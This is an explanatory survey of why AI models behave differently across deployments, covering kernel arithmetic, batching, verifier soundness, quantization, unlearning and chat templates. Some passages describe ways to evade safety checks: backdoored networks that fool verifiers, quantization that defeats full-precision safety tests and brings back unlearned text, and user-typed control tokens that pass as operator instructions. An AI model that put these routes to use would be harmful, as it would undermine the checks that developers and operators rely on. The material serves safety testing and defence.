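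Another large set of proofs holds for only one deployment target. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, on a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. They don't apply to the same libraries compiled for an Intel laptop, but they are good evidence that the shared source code has few bugs of the kind they rule out.

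### Whether proofs fail or narrow the search

Symbolic Software concludes from the libcrux faults that Cryspen prioritized the code it could verify and neglected ordinary engineering. Careful review and tests on more kinds of machine might have caught most of the faults. A bug outside the proof can still leave users unable to decrypt their messages.

Bhargavan argues that reviewers can use proofs to decide where to look. HACL\*, an older verified library, has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code, little more than 1 percent of the total. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the supporting code.

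The evidence favours Bhargavan on where the bugs are. Fonseca's and Yang's teams both searched the proved parts and found almost nothing there, while comparable unverified software had bugs in the same places. Antithesis' recent *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes bugs in unverified programs that implement Raft, the protocol in Verdi, even though Raft has a formal specification. This doesn't mean that proofs move faults into the unproved parts, since Verdi's disk code would have had the same bugs without any proof.

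None of these studies compares verification with spending the same amount on testing, so they don't settle whether verification was the best use of the money. A list of unproved parts narrows the search only if it is accurate. A reviewer who trusted libcrux's documentation would have skipped the module with the false lemma. The Ethereum Foundation describes a similar problem with SP1 Hypercube, a partly verified product in which researchers found gaps beyond the known limitations.

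## The same weights under different arithmetic

A trained AI model can give different outputs on different systems even if every processor and program works as designed, because its weights don't determine the order of its billions of additions or the rounding after each one. Strictly speaking, a refusal rate that a developer measured with one engine therefore applies only to the weights combined with that engine's arithmetic.

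### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. If a format kept three decimal digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 would give 1,250, because there is no room for the last digits of 1,253.4. Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three numbers:

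(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10^20, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped. In another of the lab's examples, eight numbers whose exact sum is zero gave 102 different results, all extremely close to zero, when a program added them in random orders.

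A language model calculates its logits from long sums of products. A GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models, can compute a whole sum on one core, or split it among several cores and add their partial results. The two methods group the numbers differently. Engineers call the programs that carry out these operations kernels.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes varying answers in text generation to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. If the batch is small, a kernel may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy, whereas in a large batch each core can compute whole sums. The same set of requests would always produce the same answers, but someone who asks the same question twice can't control which other requests are in the batch or how many there are. The lab rejects the common explanation that answers vary because a GPU's cores finish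 in an unpredictable order. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how often this matters for SGLang, a widely used engine. They used greedy decoding, in which the engine always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Changing only the server load changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent. The grouping also depends on how the engine processed the text. It differs between reading 150 tokens at once and reading 100 tokens, then generating 50. A tester who scores a finished transcript may therefore get slightly different probabilities from those that produced it.

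The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but FP16 stores 10 bits of digits and BF16 only 7, because BF16 uses more bits to cover a wider range of values. BF16's rounding errors can therefore be eight times as large as FP16's. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy scores were almost perfectly reproducible in FP32, but varied moderately in FP16 and substantially in BF16.

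### When a small change matters

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, proved limits on the effect of such changes. Let ε be the list of changes in the logits when the same weights and tokens run under different arithmetic. Its span is the largest entry minus the smallest:

span(ε) = max ε_v − min ε_u.

The span matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Let γ be the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. If span(ε) < γ, the top token cannot change, because the gap between its logit and any other token's changes by the difference between two entries of ε, which is at most the span.

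The other limit concerns random sampling. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the most by which they can differ on any event, such as "the next token begins a refusal". Wu and Xu show that this distance is at most

tanh(span(ε) / 4T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes the draw more random.

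Suppose that no logit changes by more than 0.28. The span of the changes is then at most 0.56, reached when one logit rises by 0.28 and another falls by 0.28. A token with a lead of 3.0 keeps a lead of at least 2.44, but a token with a lead of 0.1 could end up 0.46 behind. At T = 1, the total variation distance is at most tanh(0.14), or about 0.14. Two tokens with probabilities of 57 and 43 percent reach this bound if the first logit falls by 0.28 and the second rises by 0.28, which swaps their probabilities.

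Both limits apply only to the next token after identical text, so they don't restrict how far two answers can diverge once one token differs.

The figure of 0.28 is realistic. Wu and Xu ran the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 short questions and recorded the logits for the first token of each answer. When they changed the batch size from 1 to 50, the most affected logit changed by 0.28 on average, and by more than 0.41 on 5 percent of the questions. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

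| Change | Mean change in the most affected logit | Questions with a new top token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfused to fused attention, in FP32 | 0.00006 | 0 of 500 |
| FP32 to FP16 | 0.033 | 3 (0.6%) |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.26 | 9 (1.8%) |
| Hugging Face's engine to vLLM, in BF16 | 0.28 | 5 (1.0%) |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in BF16 | 0.28 | 5 (1.0%) |
| Unfused to fused attention, in BF16 | 2.08 | 40 (8.0%) |

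Attention is the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. The textbook, "unfused" version calculates a table of weightings, rounds it to the working format and then uses it in a second calculation. Fused versions combine the two calculations and keep the intermediate numbers in FP32. The two versions are mathematically equivalent and give nearly the same results in FP32. In BF16, the extra rounding had by far the largest effect in the table.

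The changes were concentrated on near-ties. The top token led the second by more than 2.31 on half the questions, but by less than 0.25 on 39 of them. The FP16 and BF16 versions with fused attention chose a different top token from FP32 on between 7.7 and 23.1 percent of those 39 questions, and on none of the other 461. Averaged over all the questions, these versions would look almost identical to FP32, but a user with a borderline request might notice a difference.

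These results cover one model on one GPU, and only the first token. Longer answers contain more near-ties, which may be why changing the load altered a larger share of answers in the mathematics test.

### Agreeing on a limit in advance

Requiring identical logits everywhere would rule out most techniques that make serving fast. Wu and Xu propose that whoever changes the arithmetic should instead write down in advance how much difference is acceptable. They call this a kernel contract, where "kernel" means the entire program that turns weights and tokens into logits. The contract compares a reference kernel, such as the one a developer used for testing, with a candidate kernel for live service.

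It has four kinds of clauses. Numerical clauses limit changes in logits and probabilities, and statistical clauses limit changes that users would see, such as a different refusal rate. Runtime clauses limit delay and memory use, so that a candidate can't pass with the optimizations that made it attractive switched off. Observability clauses require records of the software version, hardware and request sizes, which engineers need to trace a failure.

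The provider checks each clause on separate groups of prompts, which may include medical questions, long prompts or prompts on which the top two tokens are nearly tied. Some clauses must hold in every group, while others allow a fixed share of failures. The provider may just log a minor violation. It holds back the candidate or sends the affected prompts to a more precise kernel if the violation is more serious, and returns to the reference for the most serious violations.

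One clause in the researchers' trial allowed the probabilities of sampled tokens to change by an average of more than roughly 5 percent on at most 15 percent of the prompts in any group. The engine vLLM, running in BF16 with batches of 50, exceeded that average on 9.4 percent of all prompts, so a check of the whole set would have passed it. But it did so on 27.4 percent of the 62 prompts with a lead below 0.5. The contract therefore required a guarded route, such as sending those prompts to an FP16 version. The FP16 version passed every clause and was slightly faster in this test, so BF16 had no advantage there.

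Someone has to justify the limits in advance, as with the margin in an equivalence test. The trial's contract had no clause on refusals, although the format allows one. Checking live traffic means running the reference kernel as well, so a provider would probably check only a sample.

### Taking the batch out of the calculation

A provider can also remove the variation caused by batching by using batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in an order that doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. SGLang and vLLM both offer modes that use such kernels, but Xin and colleagues found that these modes took between 1.6 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request that needed reproducible output forced a whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the number of tokens generated per second by 56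 percent.

Much of this slowdown is avoidable. Many fast kernels already add each request's numbers in a fixed order, but the engine chooses a different kernel, or different settings for it, as the batch grows. The program in *Detent* analyses how the engine makes this choice, finds the few values through which the batch affects it, and holds them constant from before the service starts. With settings tuned to the expected traffic, the engine took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard version.

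Batch invariance makes a safety test more informative because a developer can run the test prompts one at a time and know that a busy server with the same settings would give the same answers. The result doesn't carry over to a different GPU, number of GPUs or engine version, because Xin and colleagues hold all of these fixed. Batch invariance also doesn't make the answers more accurate, since the rounding errors remain and only stop varying with the batch.

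This consistency also matters in reinforcement learning, which developers often use in the later stages of training. One engine may generate answers while separate software calculates how to adjust the weights, and the calculation usually assumes that both assign the same probabilities. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, a training run with standard kernels collapsed, while a run with *Detent*'s matched kernels stayed stable.

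### Refusals under batching

Near-ties could matter for safety if a model is almost equally likely to refuse a harmful request or comply with it. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* by giving models the same prompts under different batch conditions, always with greedy decoding. The safety prompts included harmful requests and questions that test for bias. Ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions served as a comparison, because a change in wording or answer is not by itself a safety problem.

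The initial study used three models with 1 to 3 billion weights and scored 31,410 results automatically. The safety label changed in 0.51 percent of cases, compared with 0.14 percent for the ordinary questions, but scoring errors seem to account for most of the apparent fragility of refusals. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were genuine. In many of the others, the model had phrased its refusal differently and the scoring program had misclassified it. The corrected rate for the full set was about 0.16 percent, which is a rough figure because only one person did the review.

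A larger study of 15 models found that safety answers generally changed no more often than answers to ordinary questions, at 0.94 times the rate. There were 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so batching made these models slightly more cautious overall. The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39 percent across models. The type of safety training did not explain the variation, but models whose wording changed often under batching also changed their refusals more often (a correlation of 0.91). These rates came from automatic scoring, so the higher ones may include many of the false alarms that the manual review exposed.

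Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch, and found no overall effect, but the test could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 changes that occurred, 28 were in the unsafe direction. This would be worrying if a larger sample showed the same pattern, but Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1 percent of cases that the requests had run together.

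The best evidence about the cause comes from a test of 55 prompts whose results had seemed to change earlier. With vLLM's standard kernels, the results changed again for 22 of them. With batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware, none changed, and even the wording stayed the same. This comparison shows that, for these small models and this engine, the kernels' dependence on the batch caused the changes. Kadadekar chose prompts that were already suspect, so 22 out of 55 doesn't estimate how often results change for ordinary prompts.

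If 0.16 percent of answers change, the refusal rate can move by at most 0.16 percentage points, even if every change goes the same way. That is well below the chance variation in a typical 1,000-prompt test. On this evidence, changing the batch size barely affects the measured refusal rate in most models, although it may change whether a model refuses a particular request. A model whose answers change more often, like the one at 2.39 percent, would need its own test under production conditions.

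Random sampling can affect refusals much more than the batch does. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated harmful prompts on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, changing the random seed, the number that determines the sampling draws. Refusal decisions flipped at an average rate of 7.8 percent at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. The engine makes no random draws at temperature 0, so something other than the seed, possibly arithmetic, must explain the flips there. A developer who tests each prompt only once at temperature 1 therefore misses the variation from sampling.

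### Scores, thresholds and searched inputs

The filters around a model are often text classifiers, which assign a label such as "harmful" and a probability. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 classifiers for tasks such as topic and sentiment classification, then ran them under different serving conditions. Changing the batch size changed no labels in FP32, but in BF16 it shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability from one label to another. The BF16 label changes occurred mainly where the two most likely labels had similar probabilities.

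A filter's decision can change even when the most likely label stays the same. Suppose a service blocks a message only when the probability of harm exceeds 90 percent. If that probability falls from 92 to 88 percent, "harmful" is still the most likely label, but the service now lets the message through. A provider that compares only the most likely labels would miss this change.

The largest effect in the study came from padding rather than rounding. Classifiers often add padding, meaning blank tokens, so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. In some of the GPT-2-based models, padding on the left changed the position numbers of the real tokens, so the model received a different input for the same text. This could change labels even when the classifier was confident. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect, but higher precision would not have helped.

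A model's output may rarely change on ordinary inputs but change often on inputs chosen to exploit the difference in arithmetic. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for slightly altered medical images that a model labelled correctly on one GPU but incorrectly when several GPUs shared the work. The search succeeded for 21 to 98 percent of the images, depending on the model and the software. Inputs near a tie can therefore be easy to find for someone who can compare the two versions, but these figures don't estimate how often a hospital would see a disagreement.

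### Proofs about an idealized network

Researchers have proved properties of some neural networks as well as testing them. A typical property is robustness, which means that every image within a stated distance of a given image gets the same label. A tiny alteration, perhaps invisible to a person, then can't change the result. A program called a verifier tries to prove this for all such images at once, which testing can't do.

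Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding errors in the running program can make a guarantee false. They found images that a verifier had declared robust, even though a program running the network gave a nearby image a different label. Rounding errors differed between implementations of the same network, so each implementation needed its own counterexamples. They concluded that a verifier must model the arithmetic that the deployed program uses. Another option is to avoid floating-point errors by using a network that calculates with integers.

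In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a function that some neural networks apply to intermediate results, never decreases as its input grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it can decrease when a program computes it with 32-bit floating-point numbers. A proof that assumes SoftSign never decreases would not apply to that program.

Some later verifiers account for rounding, but often only in their own calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound. A verifier is theoretically sound if its guarantees always hold for the exact-arithmetic network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as deployed, with the deployment system's precision and order of operations.

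The earlier sum of three numbers shows why. A sound verifier calculates a range that must contain the exact answer. If it cancels the large numbers first, the range contains only 0.1, which is correct. A deployed program that adds in the other order gets 0, which is outside the range even though the verifier's mathematics is correct.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks they had designed to behave differently in different environments. Each verifier failed to detect the bad behaviour in at least one network. The danger is greatest when someone accepts a network from an untrusted source because a verifier has approved it.

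The researchers offer no verifier that solves the problem, but they say one common method would be sound if the deployed program always performed its operations in the same order and the verifier followed that order with the same precision and rounding. Batch-invariant kernels could help meet the first condition because they stop the order from changing with the load. The guarantee would then apply to only one deployment target, and moving the network to a different GPU could require a new proof.

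Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, instead calculates a limit on the rounding error and requires a correspondingly larger lead before declaring an image robust. Murray also looked for false guarantees from an existing verifier on three networks with ordinary training. A search of the test images found none at the distances people normally use. False guarantees did exist for alterations of about two millionths or less, but these are too small to be of practical interest. When Murray assumed that an adversary could change the weights, the search also found false guarantees at normal distances, on networks that were still almost as accurate as before.

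Rounding may therefore be a minor threat to a robustness proof if the network comes from a trusted developer, but a proof that ignores rounding offers much less protection if the network comes from a stranger. Murray's method accounts for rounding in a class of simple networks and takes milliseconds per image. It approves fewer images than a verifier that ignores rounding, though only slightly fewer on most of the networks tested. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, with some standard mathematical facts taken as axioms. The guarantees are issued by a separate Python program that has not been proved correct, so it still has to be trusted.

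## Quantization and refusal

Kernels and batches affect how a system rounds a model's intermediate results. Quantization rounds the weights themselves, and much more coarsely. Most people who run a chat model on a laptop or phone use a 4-bit copy.

### From 16 bits to 4

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into groups and allows only evenly spaced values in each group. In the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the spacing for N-bit weights is

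Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where max|w| is the size of the group's largest weight, ignoring its sign. The program rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of Δ. It then stores the multiple as a small whole number, along with one value of Δ for the whole group.

Suppose the largest weight in a group, by absolute value, is −0.8. The spacing between quantization levels is 0.8/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits.

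| Original weight | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.537 | 0.5375 | 0.5 |
| 0.26 | 0.2625 | 0.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.03125 | 0 |

Quantization methods are designed to avoid different errors. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Its quantization levels range from Q2_K (roughly 2 bits per weight) to Q8_0 (roughly 8). The basic form of GGUF quantization is designed to keep each weight close to its original value.

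GPTQ and AWQ instead run sample text, known as calibration data, through the model and aim to keep each layer's output close to the original. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the ones it hasn't yet rounded to compensate for the error. AWQ finds the weights that most affect the layer's output and rescales them to reduce their rounding error.

### Why good answers don't guarantee refusals

None of these methods aims to preserve refusals. Calibration data is usually general text, such as Wikipedia articles, and contains few harmful requests, so damage that affects only refusals barely changes the measured error. Quality tests can also miss the loss of refusals on a few harmful prompts if they average scores over many prompts. The average may even rise if the test rewards detailed answers.

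Refusal may also be easier to disrupt than most behaviour. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites research showing that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply and on a single direction in the model's activations (its intermediate computed values). A small shift in either could change the whole answer to a harmful request while leaving other answers as good as before.

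### Nine copies that a quality check could approve

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether developers can skip safety tests when a quantized copy still gives good answers. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights each. It includes seven GGUF levels, five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies. Each combination answered up to 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts.

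In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points, while quality fell by no more than 2, or rose. The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
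| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies are in this table. In two others, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality collapsed along with safety, so a quality check would have caught them. A tenth combination, Mistral-7B at Q2_K, narrowly missed the table because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

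Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in GGUF copies at 5 bits or more, compared with up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. These figures come from a language model that judged the answers, while those in the table come from direct scoring. At Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit level, the judged change was also under 3 points, but one of the six copies failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks.

Kadadekar also checked whether quality measures could serve as an easier warning sign of safety problems. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, better quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others. Each correlation within a model rests on only a few formats, so the individual figures are weak, but the pattern does not support using quality as a substitute for measuring safety.

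Measurements inside the models did not distinguish the dangerous copies from the rest either. The direction associated with refusal was almost the same in every quantized copy tested, including those that had largely stopped refusing. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was no more true of the dangerous copies than of the rest. A screen based on how refusals were worded flagged all ten problem combinations, but Kadadekar had calibrated it on the same data and warns that it would need recalibrating elsewhere.

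A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers. It agreed with the original judge on 89.9 percent of them, and none of the ten combinations changed category. Both judges were language models, so they may both have missed the same errors that a person would have noticed.

A more serious complication is that Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in llama.cpp and made the AWQ and GPTQ copies with other tools, so the software may account for part of the difference between formats. The Llama-3.2-1B results are particularly suspicious, since rounding alone wouldn't normally raise a quality score by 8 points. Whatever the cause, someone deciding whether to use one of these copies would have to reject it.

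### Copies that refuse as often as before

Other tests have found little or no loss. A 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, cited in *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, while more extreme compression did worse.

Their own results are similar. They gave 313 harmful prompts to several models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. These are the results for four models with ordinary safety training.

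| Model | Refusals, 16 bits | Refusals, 4 bits | Harmful answers, 16 bits | Harmful answers, 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8% | 96.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 78.9% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 72.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 18.8% |

At 4 bits, the three Qwen3 models refused as often as before, but an internal measure of how well they separated danger from willingness to comply worsened. Prosvirnin and colleagues regard such shifts as a possible early warning. In Kadadekar's study, however, refusals collapsed while the refusal direction hardly changed, so neither internal measure can yet replace testing the models' answers.

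A developer's own test also found almost no change. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7 percent at 8 bits and 88.5 percent at 4 bits. It answered slightly more harmless requests at 4 bits than at 16. In a test with 1,000 prompts, chance could easily produce differences this small.

### What could explain the disagreement

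Some evidence suggests that quantization reduces refusal more in smaller models. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results, the smallest models had the largest drops in refusal, and the two Mistral-7B copies lost only 12 to 16 points. But Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models in either study, refused slightly more often at 4 bits. Kadadekar also cautions against applying the results to models with 13 billion weights or more. The question of whether quantization after training weakens refusal mostly doesn't apply to gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI finished training it in 4-bit form and released it that way.

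The data used during quantization can matter more than the number of bits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat with several methods, some of which also train the model to recover lost quality. Before quantization, 0.3 percent of harmful requests succeeded. With AQLM at 4 bits and a few ordinary conversations as training data, the rate rose to 18.5 percent. With harmful examples instead, it reached 77.4 percent.

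At 8 bits the same two rates were 17.1 and 75.3 percent, although the rounding was much finer. This suggests that the extra training caused most of the damage, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of rounding alone. The AWQ results are better evidence because AWQ involves no such training. With one set of sampling settings, harmful requests succeeded 25.1 percent of the time on the original and 42.4 percent on the 4-bit copy. The original's rate is far above 0.3 percent here because the researchers deliberately changed the sampling settings to make refusals less reliable.

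Scoring is another source of disagreement. In *Silent Alarm*, a program that looked for typical refusal phrases counted no refusals from one model at any precision. The model usually warned that the request was illegal and offered an alternative, which the program didn't recognize as a refusal. In Kadadekar's study, pattern matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for one copy of Mistral-7B. A consistent scoring error may cancel out in a comparison between a copy and its original, but not if quantization changes how the model words its refusals.

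### The particular rounding error

Kaya tested a different explanation, that two copies can behave differently because their rounding errors have different patterns, even if the errors are the same size. The study compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies, prompt by prompt. It also included 8-bit copies to show how much results vary when almost nothing has changed.

On 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent and its 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent. The copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so better recognition of harm does not fully explain the drop. In a second test, which measured how often a model continues a harmful reply that has already begun, Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent after quantization. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no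 significant change in either test.

To find out whether any error of the same size would do this, Kaya built artificial copies. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the 4-bit copy is W + E. Kaya shuffled E in some copies and replaced it with random noise in others, keeping its size the same. Over six such copies of each model, the average change was close to zero. Kaya then varied the amount of the real error:

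W + aE, for a = −1, ½, 1 and 2.

The change in behaviour grew roughly in proportion to a. With a = −1, which reverses every rounding error, the estimated change also reversed, although neither reversal was statistically significant on its own. So the pattern of the error matters as well as its size. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B, because its three shuffled copies averaged about half the effect of the real error.

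With half the rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B already complied 5.8 points less often. Its predictions of ordinary text had barely changed, so a quality check would probably have missed the drop in compliance.

The results also differed between methods. Q4_K_M produced no significant change in either Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B. AWQ made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful reply but did not significantly change Llama-3.2-3B's compliance. In Kadadekar's study, however, the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 23 points in an AWQ copy. The two researchers tested with different prompts and made their copies with different programs, so Llama-3.2-3B in AWQ has no single refusal rate.

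None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, although 3 to 10 percent of individual answers changed category in the harmful-reply test. Those changes largely cancelled out, so a different answer on a few prompts is little evidence that a copy's overall rate has changed.

The study is small, and its exact figures depend on the scoring. The judge labelled 21.1 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's continuations harmful, while Kaya, the only human reviewer, labelled 38.3 percent harmful. Many replies reached the length limit just as the model began to comply, and Kaya counted more of these as harmful than the judge did. Kaya's labels also showed a larger increase after quantization, of 19.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 33).

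Kaya's explanation accounts for the conflicting studies better than size or bit width alone, but it doesn't predict which copies will be dangerous. Kaya recommends using 8 bits if there is enough memory, and otherwise comparing each 4-bit copy with its original.

### Repairing a quantized model

Chen and colleagues also developed the repair method that *Q-resafe* is named after. They gave the same prompts to the original model and the quantized copy, and marked the original's answer as the better one in each pair. They then trained the copy to prefer those answers, changing only the weights that a formula scored as most important for safety. Because the other weights stayed the same, the copy should keep most of its other abilities.

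On a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair took 1.2 hours on a GPU and reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 1.8 percent, close to the original model's 0.3 percent. Changing every weight reduced the rate to 1.6 percent but took 2.1 hours, while changing only the top 20 percent of weights left it at 13.9 percent. At 2 bits, the repaired model still complied with 12.4 percent of harmful requests.

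Some safety losses are therefore easy to reverse, at least on this benchmark. But the repaired copy has new weights, so it needs its own tests of refusal and quality.

### Forgotten text that returns

Quantization can also undo unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to forget particular material, such as private or copyrighted text. Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods also designed to preserve the model's other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted material before quantization and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization.

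For example, one model scored 99.8 out of 100 for reproducing text from the novels before unlearning and 0.4 after it. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised the score to 66.0, while quantizing it to 8 bits raised it only to 0.9. A model that had never trained on the novels scored about 14 both before and after 4-bit quantization, so 4-bit quantization restored text that unlearning had not fully removed.

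Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Suppose unlearning raises a weight from 0.26 to 0.27 in the earlier example. At 4 bits, both numbers become 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they become 0.2625 and 0.26875, so the change remains. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation.

Small changes to many weights can survive quantization on average, even when rounding erases most of them individually. For example, suppose 1,000 weights are spread evenly between allowed values that are 0.1 apart. If each weight rises by 0.01, about 100 of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.01.

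Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace much of the problem to an earlier rounding step. Some popular unlearning programs store the weights in BF16 during training. The next BF16 number above 0.5 is about 0.5039, so if a training step adds 0.00001 to a weight of 0.5, the result rounds back to 0.5, and repeating the step never changes the weight.

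In the affected programs, 83 to 95 percent of the weights stayed frozen in this way. Only weights close to zero could change, and some 4-bit formats round most of those changes away. Yuan and Yuan then switched to stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates survive on average. With no other change to the training, the score for reproducing news text after 4-bit quantization fell from 30.2 to 0.09.

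Full training had made the models forget more than intended, which might have exaggerated the benefit. When Yuan and Yuan stopped training earlier, quantization raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 with stochastic rounding. After full training and 4-bit quantization, the models with stochastic rounding also scored lower on knowledge they were meant to keep, at 33.6 compared with 45.6 under ordinary rounding.

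The two studies differ on GPTQ and AWQ. Zhang and colleagues found that forgotten text returned with both. Yuan and Yuan saw little verbatim text return when each group had 128 weights, but much more returned with GPTQ when the groups were larger. Group size may explain the difference, but Zhang and colleagues did not report theirs.

Newer unlearning methods also survive quantization better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent return of unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the score for reproducing news text by 4.7 points to 5.8, still well below the 20.1 of a model never trained on the articles. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adapts both the unlearning and the quantization,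 and also reports more durable forgetting.

Safety training can be fragile for the same reason. In a small experiment with Qwen2.5, Yuan and Yuan trained a model to refuse rather than forget, and the frozen weights again made the training less robust to 4-bit quantization. Developers who store weights in BF16 during safety training can check for frozen weights by counting how many changed.

Published research also shows that someone can deliberately make a full-precision check uninformative about the quantized copy.

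## Serving software, prompts and filters around the model

Even an exact copy of a model's weights, at the precision the developer tested, can behave less safely than the tested product. The serving software controls what text the model receives, how each token is chosen and which answers reach the user. A developer's safety scores may depend on this whole setup, but customers who download the weights or use a developer interface may not get all of it.

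### The text the model receives

With the gpt-oss models, an operator's rules lose their priority over a user's requests if the chat template puts both in user messages. Templates also depend on the tokenizer, which converts text into token numbers. Using another model's tokenizer would produce nonsense that somebody would notice at once, but small mismatches are harder to spot. The tokenizer may split a control marker into ordinary text tokens, so the input no longer contains the message boundary used in training. It may also convert a marker typed by a user into a real control token, which can make the user's text look like the operator's.

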